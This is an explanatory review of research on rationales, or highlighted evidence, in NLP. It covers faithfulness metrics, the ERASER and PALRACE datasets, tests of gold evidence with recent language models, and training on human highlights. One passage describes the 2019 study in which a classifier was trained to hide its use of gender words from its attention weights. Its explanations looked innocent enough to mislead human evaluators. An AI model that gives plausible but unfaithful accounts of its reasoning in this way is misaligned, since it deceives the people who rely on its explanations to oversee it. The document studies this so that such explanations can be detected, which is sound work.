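# Whether highlighted evidence makes language models easier to interpret and more robust

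## What a rationale is and what is claimed for it

In natural language processing, a rationale is the part of a text that a person or a program marks as the reason for an answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of 65 datasets that record people's explanations, uses the example of a film review whose writer calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and is "not going to waste any more words on it". A program that sorts reviews by sentiment should label this one negative, and a person justifying that label would probably mark "extraordinarily horrendous" as the rationale.

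Researchers also call a rationale a highlight, and some prefer that word because "rationale" suggests a human-like intention behind a program's output. A human rationale is one that people marked, usually annotators whom researchers asked why a label or an answer is right. A free-text explanation gives the reason in new sentences instead. The difference matters when the reason is not in the text. In another of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples, one sentence has a race dog running on the track and a second has the same dog running around his yard. The sentences conflict because people do not usually have race tracks in their yards. An annotator can mark "track" and "yard", but that fact is in neither sentence. More generally, Hartmann and Sonntag (2022) write in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* that a highlight conveys only which parts of the input matter. An annotator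 also has nothing to mark for some labels, such as "no attack" for a comment that contains no personal attack.

The idea is older than current language models. Zaidan and colleagues trained text classifiers on annotators' rationales in 2007, and in 2016 Lei and colleagues built a neural model that selects its own rationale and bases its answer on it. Large crowdsourced collections followed from 2018. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats highlights as one form of explanation alongside free text and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The word "rationale" has also shifted in meaning. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) deals with fine-tuning on rationales, including synthetic ones that language models generate.

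### Four uses of the same marked words

Marked evidence can enter a system at four different points, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

People can give a model the evidence when it answers. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *PALRACE* with reading-comprehension questions from school exams, replacing the passage with only the words that human readers had marked, or the sentences around those words. This measures what a model can do once people have found the evidence, not whether it could have found the evidence alone. Hase and Bansal (2021) warn in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that free-text explanations often leak the label, so gains that come from human labelling can be mistaken for a better model.

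The marks can also shape training and then vanish, so that at test time the model gets the whole text and no help. Hartmann and Sonntag describe the dominant method, which adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_CLS + L_EXP, where L_EXP = Σ dist(aᵢ, âᵢ)

L_CLS penalises wrong labels. In L_EXP, aᵢ is the human mark on word i (usually 1 or 0), âᵢ is the importance the model assigns to the same word, and the sum grows as the two diverge. The model's importance scores often come from attention, a component that combines the representations of the words in a text into a weighted sum, with weights computed afresh for each text. Because the weights add up to one, people often read a large weight as a sign that the model "focuses on" that word. Training that pulls these weights towards a target such as a human rationale is called attention regularisation.

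A select-then-answer model has two parts. The selector picks a rationale from the input, and the predictor answers using only that rationale. Such a model is usually compared with a full-text model, which answers from the whole input. Human rationales can help train the selector, but Lei and colleagues' design can also learn from the answers alone.

Finally, a model can read the whole input, answer, and report its evidence alongside the answer or afterwards. The report may come from the model's attention weights, from a separate procedure that scores each word, or from a text generator trained on human explanations. This arrangement does not guarantee that the report matches the computation that produced the answer.

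Hase and Bansal sort the field differently, by whether explanations serve as inputs to the model, as targets for it to produce, or as a prior that constrains what it can learn. They argue that the same information can in principle do the same job in any of these roles. That helps to explain why researchers have tried so many methods, and why readers need to check which use a paper tested when it reports that "rationales help."

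### The claims, and the meanings of "robust"

Papers in this literature repeatedly claim that rationales make models more accurate, less dependent on fine-tuning, and more robust, and that they yield answers a reader can check. Zou and colleagues make all four claims.

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task at hand. Zou and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had not been fine-tuned, though even the latter had a final layer trained for the task. They report that fine-tuning made less difference to the score when the models received human rationales in place of the passage. The claim about checkable answers has weaker support in their paper, because their models received rationales but never produced any. Zou and colleagues hope the dataset will make it possible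 to build an interpretable model that both answers and shows its evidence.

The claim that rationales improve accuracy assumes that they give the model information it neither has nor could infer. Hase and Bansal doubt this for some tasks, since large models store a great deal of knowledge and can often infer the task from the input. On an artificial task they designed, a model that could look up relevant past explanations scored above 95%, while models without explanations scored below 65%. The same method brought no improvement on three existing datasets.

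"Robust" is the slipperiest word in the list. Studies use it, or the claim behind it, for at least five things:

- Zou and colleagues call a model robust when its accuracy depends little on how developers fine-tuned it.
- Some researchers care about domain shift, which means testing a model on texts of another kind or source than those it learned from. Hartmann and Sonntag treat accuracy under such a shift as an aim of its own.
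- Others want models to ignore spurious cues. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it.
- *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) tests models with inserted-text attacks, which add a misleading sentence at test time without changing the right answer. A robust model still answers correctly.
- A rationale can be robust as well as an answer. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) looks for attacks that change the selected evidence while the prediction stays the same.

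A model can be robust in one of these senses without being robust in another, so a study that shows one kind of robustness has not shown the others. In the 2024 attack experiments on film reviews and a reading-comprehension dataset, training that made the models' predictions more robust did not significantly stabilize their rationales.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because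 the judge has no reason to doubt it. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, expect the problem to be worse in large language models than in simpler ones.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, built such a case on purpose. Their models read short biographies and had to tell surgeons from other physicians. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words like "she" and "Mr." became a useful spurious cue. One of their networks got 96.4% right with those words available and 93.3% without them. In its ordinary form it put about half of its attention on them. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss:

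R = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the share of attention on gender words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches one. After this training the share fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, but accuracy stayed at 96.4%, higher than the network achieved without gender words, so it was still using them. Attention usually applies to representations that already contain information from neighbouring words, so the network could get the gender cue from the representations of other words. A highlight based on the new weights shows words about medical practice, and participants in the researchers' human study concluded that the model did not rely on gender.

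Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness cannot be measured by asking people, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Agreement with the correct answers is also a poor test, since a faithful explanation should account for the model's mistakes too. They are equally wary of user studies. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided. Sun distinguishes this benefit from faithfulness and calls it utility, the degree to which an explanation helps someone reach a goal.

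What remains is to test explanations against the model's behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two identically behaving models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The explanation should therefore not jump when a small change to the text leaves the decision alone.
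- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. If so, deleting the important parts should change the decision, and deleting the unimportant ones should not.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all of these, and they think a strict verdict of "faithful" or "unfaithful" is the wrong goal. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

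### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the deletion test into two numbers, building on earlier work by Yu and colleagues. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it chose when it read the full text. Then:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without rationale)

Suppose that the rationale in the film review covers both the insult and the refusal to waste more words, and that a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.90 on the marked words alone and 0.40 on the review without them. Sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. The marked words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full review, and without them the model would switch to "positive". A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and,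 despite the name, sufficiency close to zero. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its prediction when the rationale was removed.

If only "extraordinarily horrendous" is marked, the refusal to waste words stays in the text and still sounds negative. The probability might then drop only to 0.85 and comprehensiveness to 0.10, even if the model did use the marked words. The assumption of independent contributions fails here, and deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike anything the model saw in training. For this reason, Wiegreffe and Marasović regard comprehensiveness as a way to make faithfulness measurable and do not require a valid highlight to have it.

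Many methods score every word but don't pick a definite set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the differences.

### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER stands for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning. It puts seven existing English datasets, each with human rationales, into one format. The texts range from single sentences to full medical articles.

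| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Source of the rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 4,761 | Medical experts |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | The source passage of each question; crowdworkers for 199 test documents |
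| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | An author of the original dataset; two hired annotators for the test reviews |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | Crowdworkers, who marked sentences |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer that depends on several sentences | 303 | Crowdworkers, who marked sentences |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question about common sense | 28 | Crowdworkers, who marked words |
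| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | Crowdworkers, who marked words |

The original annotators worked under different instructions, so "human rationale" does not mean quite the same thing across the collection. In MultiRC, the marks were used to confirm that a question needed several sentences. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction, but were allowed to mark words only in the second for a neutral pair, where neither entailment nor contradiction held. Wiegreffe and Marasović doubt that highlights can justify the neutral label at all.

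Most instructions also asked for enough evidence rather than all of it, so a model that marked a second, equally good sentence would lose points for disagreeing with the annotator. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive annotation of some test documents. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, spending an average of 31 minutes on each. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ to 0.85 on FEVER. The team did not measure it for the trial reports.

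ERASER scores three things separately: the answers, the overlap between the model's rationales and the human ones, and faithfulness, using the two formulas. A model's span counts as a match if the words it shares with a human span make up more than half of the words in either span. If an annotator marks six words and a model marks four of them plus one other, the overlap is 4/7, or 0.57, and the span counts. For methods that score every word, the benchmark measures how well the scores rank human-marked words above the others. All of these overlap scores measure plausibility.

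The first results show why it helps to keep the scores separate. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the input words for one model in several ways. Attention weights agreed better with the human marks (0.417) than did LIME (0.280), a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting answers. But LIME had better comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129) and about the same sufficiency. Across the seven datasets, attention agreed best with the human marks on five, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On CoS-E, though, attention agreed with the human marks only slightly better than a random ranking did (0.606 against 0.594).

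The benchmark reports no faithfulness scores for select-then-answer models. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as faithful by construction, because the predictor sees only the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg would still require a test, because they hold that claims that a model is interpretable by design must pass the same checks as explanations produced after the fact.

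## Giving a model the evidence that people selected

The most direct way to find out how much a rationale helps a model is to give it one that people selected. If the model's answers don't improve, there is little point in building a model that finds the same words itself. If they do improve, the gain is a rough estimate of how much a good selector could add. PALRACE is a useful place to start because its annotators had a real incentive to mark the right words, and because Zou and colleagues draw conclusions from it that their results only partly support.

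### How PALRACE collected its rationales

The 800 passages come from RACE, a large set of English exam questions for Chinese school students. Each passage has one question with four options. Two graduate students checked every answer, corrected typos and kept only questions whose answers were hard to guess without the passage. 520 of the questions are "local" and ask for a cause, a stated fact or an inference, as in "Who experienced the German occupation?" The other 280 are "global" and ask for the theme, the best title or the purpose of the whole passage.

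The annotators were 179 Chinese university students, with at least 26 working on each question type. They read the passage and the question but not the options, and marked up to five words that mattered for the answer. At least a week later, they answered the questions from a masked passage, with every letter of the unmarked words replaced by "z". Their bonus depended on this second test, so they had good reason to mark words that would be enough to answer the question.

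Annotators who saw only the marked words got 73.4% of the questions right. New readers who had the whole passage, 25 for each question, averaged 77.9%. The annotators' score may be slightly too high, because each had read half of the test passages in full a week earlier and might have remembered something.

Zou and colleagues pooled the annotators' marks and kept the five words chosen most often. They then gave a model either those five words or the complete sentences containing them, instead of the passage. This evidence reflected the consensus of dozens of readers, so it is probably better than what a dataset with two or three annotators can offer.

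### What the rationales did to the scores

The main results are for the large versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three language models from 2018 and 2019. The table gives accuracy with the passage and then with the rationale sentences. Its last two columns combine the published scores for the six question types. The human readers in the bottom row saw only the marked words.

| | All 800 questions | Local questions (520) | Global questions (280) |
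|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 70.88% → 81.13% | 66.7% → 81.3% | 78.6% → 80.7% |
| ALBERT-large | 80.75% → 82.62% | 78.7% → 82.7% | 84.6% → 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.75% → 89.25% | 87.9% → 89.6% | 90.4% → 88.6% |
| Human readers | 77.9% → 73.4% | 77.5% → 76.4% | 78.8% → 67.8% |

The rationales added less for models that were already better at reading the passage. BERT-large gained ten points, or 82 more right answers, 76 of them on local questions. RoBERTa-large gained half a point, or four questions in 800. A score near 89% on 800 questions has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a half-point difference is little evidence of any gain.

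Accuracy also fell on some question types, which the averages don't show. All three models did worse on Theme questions, with RoBERTa-large falling from 94% to 84%. Human accuracy fell from 78.75% to 65.02% on Purpose questions, by about nine points on Theme and by about eleven on Title. Zou and colleagues nonetheless write that human performance "did not strongly differ" between the passage and the rationales, and take this as confirmation that the rationales are sufficient. Their conclusion is fair for local questions, such as who did something, which a few words can answer. But it is wrong for global questions, because the theme of a passage is spread over all of it and can't be marked with five words.

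Another problem with the comparison is that the models may have had more training in the rationale condition. All three had trained on RACE. For the rationale condition, Zou and colleagues then fine-tuned them again on PALRACE, using ten-fold cross-validation. In each round they trained on 70% of the questions, used 20% to decide when to stop and tested on the remaining 10%, so that every question was tested once. They describe no such step for the passage condition. If there was none, the rationale models had both better evidence and about 560 extra training questions of exactly the kind in the test.

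Extra training on 560 questions seems unlikely to explain all of BERT-large's ten-point gain, given how much RACE data the model had already been trained on. But it could easily explain the gains of 1.9 points for ALBERT-large and half a point for RoBERTa-large. A fair test would give the passage models the same extra training.

### Does the evidence make fine-tuning matter less?

Zou and colleagues report that rationales narrowed the gap between fine-tuned and untuned models. The untuned models generally did best with just the five marked words and got worse when given more text. Zou and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to find key information, and does less to help it combine a few key words into an answer.

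The narrowing is plausible, but the inference is weaker because the five words also make the question easier to interpret. If annotators mark a person's name for the question about the German occupation, a model can answer by picking the option that contains the same name, without using grammar or understanding the passage.

The paper's simplest model uses GloVe, a list of fixed numerical vectors for words. The model adds up the vectors of the words in the evidence, does the same for each option, and picks the option whose total points in the direction most similar to the evidence's. It ignores word order, yet with human rationales it could match BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT. So for many questions the marked words seem to turn reading comprehension into word matching, and an untuned model's success with them doesn't show that it could interpret the sentences they came from.

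PALRACE also lacks a control with randomly chosen words or sentences, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from having the right words rather than just fewer words.

The paper's claim that models with rationales are "more robust" rests only on this narrower gap. Zou and colleagues did not test the models on texts from another source or add misleading sentences to the passages. Even if they had added such sentences before the annotation, careful annotators would have left most of them unmarked, so the resistance of a model that receives only the marked words would have come from the annotators.

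### Where human rationales help and where they hurt

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, separated the two things that PALRACE seems to change at once. They compared three ways of training and testing RoBERTa:

- train on full texts and test on full texts;
- train on full texts and test on human rationales alone;
- train on human rationales alone and test on them too.

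They expected the full-text model to do best on every dataset, because it has all the information and is trained and tested on the same kind of text. On four of the six datasets, it did worse than at least one of the models that were given only rationales at test time. The table orders the datasets by length and gives the researchers' overall verdicts in the right-hand column.

| Dataset | Task | Average words | Share marked | Accuracy from rationales alone |
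|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 774 | 11% | Strong |
| MultiRC | Judge an answer to a question | 322 | 23% | Strong |
| FEVER | Check a claim | 321 | 24% | Strong |
| WikiAttack | Detect personal attacks in Wikipedia comments | 52 | 19% | Poor |
| e-SNLI | Relate two sentences | 21 | 25% | Mixed |
| SST | Positive or negative, short excerpts | 19 | 35% | Poor |

The three datasets with strong results are the three with long texts. Six datasets that differ in many other ways are too few to prove that length matters, but the pattern makes sense if rationales help mainly by removing irrelevant text. That explanation also fits the PALRACE results, where BERT-large gained most on questions about one particular point in a longer passage.

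The failures have several causes, some of which show up in single examples. One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The passage names the album in one sentence and begins the next with "It was released on July 1, 1997". The human rationale leaves out the album's title, and without it the model's confidence in its prediction fell by 0.995. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the first sentence and is "laying" on it in the second. Those two highlighted words would be enough for a person, but the model had not learned that they conflict, and its confidence also fell sharply.

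Non-attacking comments in WikiAttack have no attack to mark as evidence. About 35% of the words in attacking comments are marked, compared with fewer than 5% in the rest. SST's rationales come from an algorithm that picks out phrases people had rated as strongly positive or negative, so nobody chose them to justify the overall label. The SST excerpts are also so short that they contain little irrelevant text to remove.

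The mixed result on e-SNLI is somewhat suspect. Accuracy dropped when the model trained on full text was given only rationales, and rose significantly once RoBERTa had trained on rationales too. The model may have got used to reading fragments, but the marking pattern also hints at the label. Annotators marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other and only 16% for neutral pairs, where their instructions let them mark only the second sentence. A model trained on these fragments could learn that an empty first sentence means "neutral" without comparing the two sentences. Carton and colleagues also think the uneven marking probably contributes to the odd results on this dataset.

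### Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy

The same experiments show that the sufficiency score alone can't establish whether a rationale is good enough to answer from. When the full-text model saw only the rationale, its confidence fell by about 0.15 on average on MultiRC and by almost the same amount on SST, but its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

Part of the trouble is that models have default answers. One WikiAttack comment reads "makes sense . have a good one ." and has no marked words at all. With the whole comment gone, the model's confidence in "no attack" fell by only 0.029, because it predicts "no attack" for an empty text anyway. The empty rationale therefore looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring against the empty text. In the ordinary case their corrected score comes to:

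share recovered = [p(rationale only) − p(empty text)] / [p(full text) − p(empty text)]

As before, p is the probability of the label the model chose from the full text. If p is 0.90 with the full text, 0.50 with no text and 0.80 with the rationale, the rationale recovers 0.30 of a possible 0.40, or 75%. An empty rationale recovers 0%, however high p is with no text.

They also deleted words at random from the human rationales and tracked how quickly the model's confidence fell. It fell slowly on the two review datasets and WikiAttack, where the rationales are redundant because a hostile review, for example, usually contains several hostile phrases. It fell quickly on MultiRC, e-SNLI and FEVER. An automatic selector that finds most of the evidence may therefore do nearly as well as human annotators on a film review, but much worse on a question that requires three sentences together.

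### How far the upper-bound argument goes

Researchers often treat a model's score with human evidence as an upper bound. The reasoning is that a selector can at best find the evidence that people found, so a model that scores 71% on passages and 81% on human rationales has ten points to gain from better selection. Carton and colleagues argue along these lines that, for most of their datasets, a component that imitated human marks perfectly could raise accuracy. (In 2022 Carton and other colleagues took up the question of whether training can capture that gain.)

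The argument is most useful when the evidence people selected helps a model little. If RoBERTa-large gets four more questions right out of 800 when given the evidence that dozens of readers agreed on, a selector trained to copy those readers will not help it much. And if a model still fails when given the right evidence, the problem isn't in finding that evidence.

However, the score is a ceiling only for selectors that copy people's choices. Another selector might find words that suit the model better. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) calls the annotated evidence "not a guaranteed ceiling". On his synthetic test, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.903 with the annotated evidence alone and 0.975 with passages that a simple keyword search retrieved, perhaps because those passages included useful neighbouring text. *Query-Guided RoPE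 Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) also treats its hand-marked condition as a reference and not a strict upper bound. It tests that condition on a single small model because marking evidence by hand is expensive, which may be one reason such experiments with large models are hard to find.

The more serious limit is that people have already done part of the task. Zou and colleagues' annotators had to understand the question, read the passage and work out roughly what the answer was before they could decide which five words to keep. In many other datasets, the annotators knew the correct label when they marked the text. So the ten points BERT-large gained do not measure what it would gain from better search alone, because choosing the words took some comprehension that a selector would have to supply itself.

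### Does the gain persist in current models?

Giving a model human-selected evidence helps in the experiments from 2025 and 2026, though the size of the benefit varies a great deal with the model and the text. Researchers now usually call this evidence "gold" evidence and the condition in which the model receives it an "oracle" setting.

Xia's experiment has the clearest design. He gave each model the same questions with no text, with the full text, with three retrieved chunks of text, and with the gold evidence alone. One set of questions uses synthetic texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in which a program placed the evidence. The other comes from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage and have their supporting facts annotated. The scores below are F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct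 answer. Each row covers 200 questions.

| Model and test | No text | Full text | Retrieved chunks | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, synthetic | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B, synthetic | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Gemma3-12B, synthetic | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
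| Gemma3-12B, HotpotQA | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |

Models did better with the gold evidence than with the full text in every row. The gap is very large on the synthetic texts and between 0.03 and 0.12 on HotpotQA. Length explains much of the synthetic result. In a larger set of these texts, Xia measured how much of the benefit of gold evidence a model keeps when given the full text. Qwen2.5-14B kept 99.9% at 4,000 tokens and 16.3% at 32,000. The other two models fell to similar levels.

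The HotpotQA rows also show that answer quality depends heavily on who or what selects the evidence. Compared with the full text, annotated evidence improved the answers, but keyword search made them considerably worse because it missed facts needed to answer the questions. Better retrieval narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

Xia sorted the HotpotQA questions into 38 groups. In nine or ten of them, depending on the model, adding the gold evidence did not raise the score. Those groups all contained comparison questions, and in them Qwen3-14B scored 0.742 from the question alone and 0.703 with the gold evidence. This fits Hase and Bansal's doubts about giving large models information they already have.

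Other tests suggest that gold evidence does not make up for a weaker model. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025), gold evidence taken from the process that generated the data improved overall results, particularly for weaker models, but no model became perfect. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B only the manually annotated evidence, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had to read the full input. Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest accuracy, at 89.2%.

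### Marking the evidence or cutting everything else

PALRACE and Xia's gold condition both remove the rest of the text. The alternative is to leave the text intact and mark the important parts, as a person does with a highlighter pen. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, compared the two, although in their experiments a small trained model chose the spans and not people. It could tag up to 15% of the HotpotQA text, and Qwen3-14B then answered. These are the shares of answers that matched the correct one exactly:

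| What Qwen3-14B received | Exact matches on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 55.6% |
| Full text with random spans tagged | 52.1% |
| Selected spans alone | 52.5% |
| Full text with selected spans tagged | 60.6% |

The random tags, a kind of control that PALRACE lacks, show that tags by themselves don't help on this task. Keeping only the selected spans hurt performance, which seems to conflict with Xia's finding that gold evidence alone beats the full text. This is probably because the annotated facts in HotpotQA include the links between passages, while a trained selector may miss some of them, so keeping the surrounding text is safer. On a product-recommendation task with long, noisy purchase histories, the selected spans alone beat the plain text, but tagging them in the full text worked even better. *Look Twice* (2026), which tests questions about images with model-selected evidence,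 also found that discarding everything else helped on one dataset and could remove useful context on another.

When Li and colleagues added irrelevant documents, the benefit of tagging shrank from 5.0 points at about 2,000 tokens to 2.0 points at 32,000. Xia found the opposite trend for gold evidence, which became more valuable as texts grew. Annotated evidence stays correct however much text surrounds it, while a trained selector has more chances to go wrong. (A model can also mark evidence for itself, as in Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, and *HoT* (2025), but then nobody has supplied anything.)

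### How much of the work the annotators do

The test closest in spirit to PALRACE is in *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses much stronger models. Its questions are about PDF documents that average 51 pages and are full of tables and charts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and 13 human annotators supplied the answers and the evidence. Feng and colleagues gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the annotators' evidence in stages. They started with only the relevant pages, then added the coordinates of the relevant regions, and finally added written statements of the facts in those regions.

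The pages alone raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.1 points and that of Qwen3-VL-235B, a weaker open model, by 11.6 points. Adding the coordinates, the nearest thing here to a highlight, helped very little. The written facts produced by far the largest gain. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 92.0% and the small Ministral3-8B reached 78.6%, compared with 70.5% and 36.2% in the benchmark's main results, where the models had to find and read everything themselves.

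A written fact is not a rationale in the sense of marked text, because someone has read the table and put its content into words. Showing these models where the evidence was raised their scores by a few points, but giving them a person's written reading of it raised scores far more. A study that reports only the final score could easily credit the whole gain to "evidence".

Giving the stronger models only the correct pages improved their answers but could lower their scores for pointing to the evidence. With the full document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to mark their evidence by drawing large boxes around whole tables, which often happened to include the right row. With only the correct pages, they sometimes drew a small box around the wrong row.

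## Training on human highlights: effect on accuracy

When human highlights are used only in training, a higher test score has to come from something the model learned, because the model gets no human highlights at test time.

There is good reason to expect highlights to improve accuracy. The label on a 700-word film review tells a learning algorithm that the review is negative, but not which words made it so. With enough reviews, the algorithm can learn which words matter, because "boring" appears mostly in negative reviews and "Tuesday" appears in both kinds. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) argued in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* that highlights could let an algorithm learn from fewer examples.

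### Deleting the evidence

The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method of the time. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and predicts "positive" if the total is above a threshold. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to put each training review's total clearly on the correct side of that threshold.

Zaidan and colleagues added another requirement. For each highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review without that phrase, which they called a contrast example. The copy lacks something the annotator found important, so the classifier should be less sure about it than about the original. Written as a constraint on the weights:

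y (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ)

Here w·x is the score of the full review, w·v is the score of the copy, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. μ is the gap the two scores should have. Training penalises the slack ξ, which is zero when the gap is wide enough and grows with any shortfall.

Suppose a positive review scores 1.2 and the copy without "the romance was enchanting" scores 0.9. If μ is 0.5, the gap of 0.3 is too small and ξ is 0.4. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the weights of the words missing from the copy. The classifier records only whether a word occurs, so if "the" and "was" also appear elsewhere in the review, the extra weight goes to "romance" and "enchanting".

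One member of the team highlighted an average of 8.55 phrases in each of 1,800 reviews. The test set was another 200 reviews. With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, or about seven more correct answers out of 200. When only half of the training reviews had highlights, accuracy was still 91.7%.

Highlights helped when added to the full reviews but not when used in place of them. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed, and both did worse than one trained normally on the full reviews.

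### Pulling attention towards the evidence

Attention regularisation applies the same idea to neural networks. It adds the attention penalty described earlier to the ordinary loss, with a factor λ that sets how much the penalty counts:

L = L_task + λ L_attention

In the version that Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, tested, the target spreads attention evenly over the highlighted words and leaves almost none for the others. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

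L_attention = Σ tᵢ ln(tᵢ / aᵢ)

where tᵢ is the target for word i and aᵢ is the model's attention to it. Take the five-word sentence "The plot was dreadfully boring", in which an annotator has marked the last two words:

| | The | plot | was | dreadfully | boring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attention early in training | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
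| Attention later in training | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Early on, the penalty is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.15) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.95. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, L_task is −ln 0.80 = 0.22. With λ at 0.5, the total loss is 0.22 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.70. Later the penalty falls to 0.23, and if the model still gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, the total loss is 0.34.

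So the loss has halved, although the prediction is no better. Directing a model's attention to the right words is meant to help it label new sentences more accurately, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A model can shift its attention and still use the old cue, as with the network whose attention weights hid its use of gender words. The target is also crude, because it treats "dreadfully" and "boring" as equally important when "boring" alone would be enough to label the sentence.

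### Predicting the label and the rationale together

Joint training asks the model to produce the highlight as well as the label. A shared network reads the text and computes a representation of each word. One output layer then predicts the label, while another predicts which words the annotator marked. Training minimises both errors at once:

L = −log p(label | text) − log p(rationale | text)

Both errors adjust the shared network. If the network gets better at recognising evidence, the layer that predicts the label can use that improvement, but won't necessarily do so. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) presents an early, related method. It models how an annotator who already knows the right weights would choose phrases to mark, then uses the observed marks to help infer those weights.

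In *FiD-Ex*, Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020) numbered the sentences of each input and trained a text-generating model to write its answer followed by the numbers of the evidence sentences. The model reached 97.5% on film reviews. However, all the versions they compared learned to produce rationales, so the results don't show whether this improved the answers. The largest gain on film reviews, from 89.0% to 97.0%, came from letting the model read more of each review.

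Hase and Bansal are doubtful about this approach for free-text explanations. None of the earlier studies they reviewed had improved task accuracy by training models to write explanations. They find it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without any change in its task performance.

### Measuring an explanation by what it teaches

Pruthi and colleagues compared attention regularisation with joint training as part of a broader attempt to measure the value of explanations. They treat explaining as a kind of teaching. A teacher, either a person or a model, labels some texts and marks its reasons. One student model trains on the texts and labels, and another also trains on the marks. Both students then label new texts without seeing any marks. The value of the explanations is how much more often the student trained with marks agrees with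 the teacher.

They give the example of applicants who study a university's past admission decisions. Good reasons from the committee would help the applicants predict future decisions, but "We received far too many applications" would not.

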